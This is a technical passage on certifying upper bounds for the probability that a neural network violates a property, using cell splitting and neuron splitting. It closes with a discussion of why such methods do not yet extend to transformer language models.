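The time box splitting would need to bring the upper bound down to one in a million depends heavily on the exponent. For N5,3, the bound would have to fall by a factor of 5,400. This would take over a billion years at the rate predicted for five inputs, or about a year at the faster rate measured in the first minute on N5,3. If the network has no violations and f stays above some positive margin, the loop eventually settles every cell and proves that p is 0.

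A small violating region is not always hard to bound. Consider

$$f(x_1, x_2) = |x_1 - 0.5| + |x_2 - 0.5| - r$$

on the unit square, which is negative only in a small diamond around the center. With r = 0.0007, p is about 10⁻⁶. Each time the loop halves the sides, only the four cells that touch the center remain undecided, because f rises steeply in every direction. After about 150 square cells, the undecided mass is below 4 × 10⁻⁶. Plain sampling would need at least 1.7 million inputs to prove an upper bound that low with 99.9% confidence.

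A network takes a lot of computation to certify when its output stays close to zero over a large region without becoming negative. Every cell in that region needs tight bounds, even though the region adds nothing to the violation probability p. A network that barely satisfies a property on most inputs can therefore be harder to certify than one that clearly violates it in a small region.

Neuron splitting avoids the boxes but, as Wang and Tsiotras ran it, cannot certify rare failures either. With 100,000 samples, their confidence formula requires a margin of at least 6 × 10⁻⁵ between the estimate and the threshold, even if the estimates have no variance. The noise they truncated adds another 0.3%. They tested only whether failures are rarer than 5%, and at that threshold neither the margin nor the truncation matters much.

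### Transformers and language models

None of the cell-based experiments described so far involves a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The largest networks in them are image classifiers. The obstacles to using transformers are the size of the input space and the looseness of the bounds in large networks. Linear bound propagation does not rule transformers out, since the library that Boetius and colleagues build on handles many architectures.

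A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) has 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts, slightly more than the number of inputs in the eight-variable census problem that PV could not solve in an hour. Each further token multiplies the number by 50,000. A box could in principle cover many prompts at once, but the model represents each token as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a box around the lists of unrelated tokens also contains a great many points that correspond to no token. The bounds would have to hold for these points too.

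Adding Gaussian noise to those lists of numbers while keeping the prompt fixed would be closer to the image problems that BaB-prob can sometimes solve. The resulting bound would describe the model's behavior around one prompt, not the probability of a violation over the prompts that users write. The distribution of those prompts has no known formula, and one can only sample from it.
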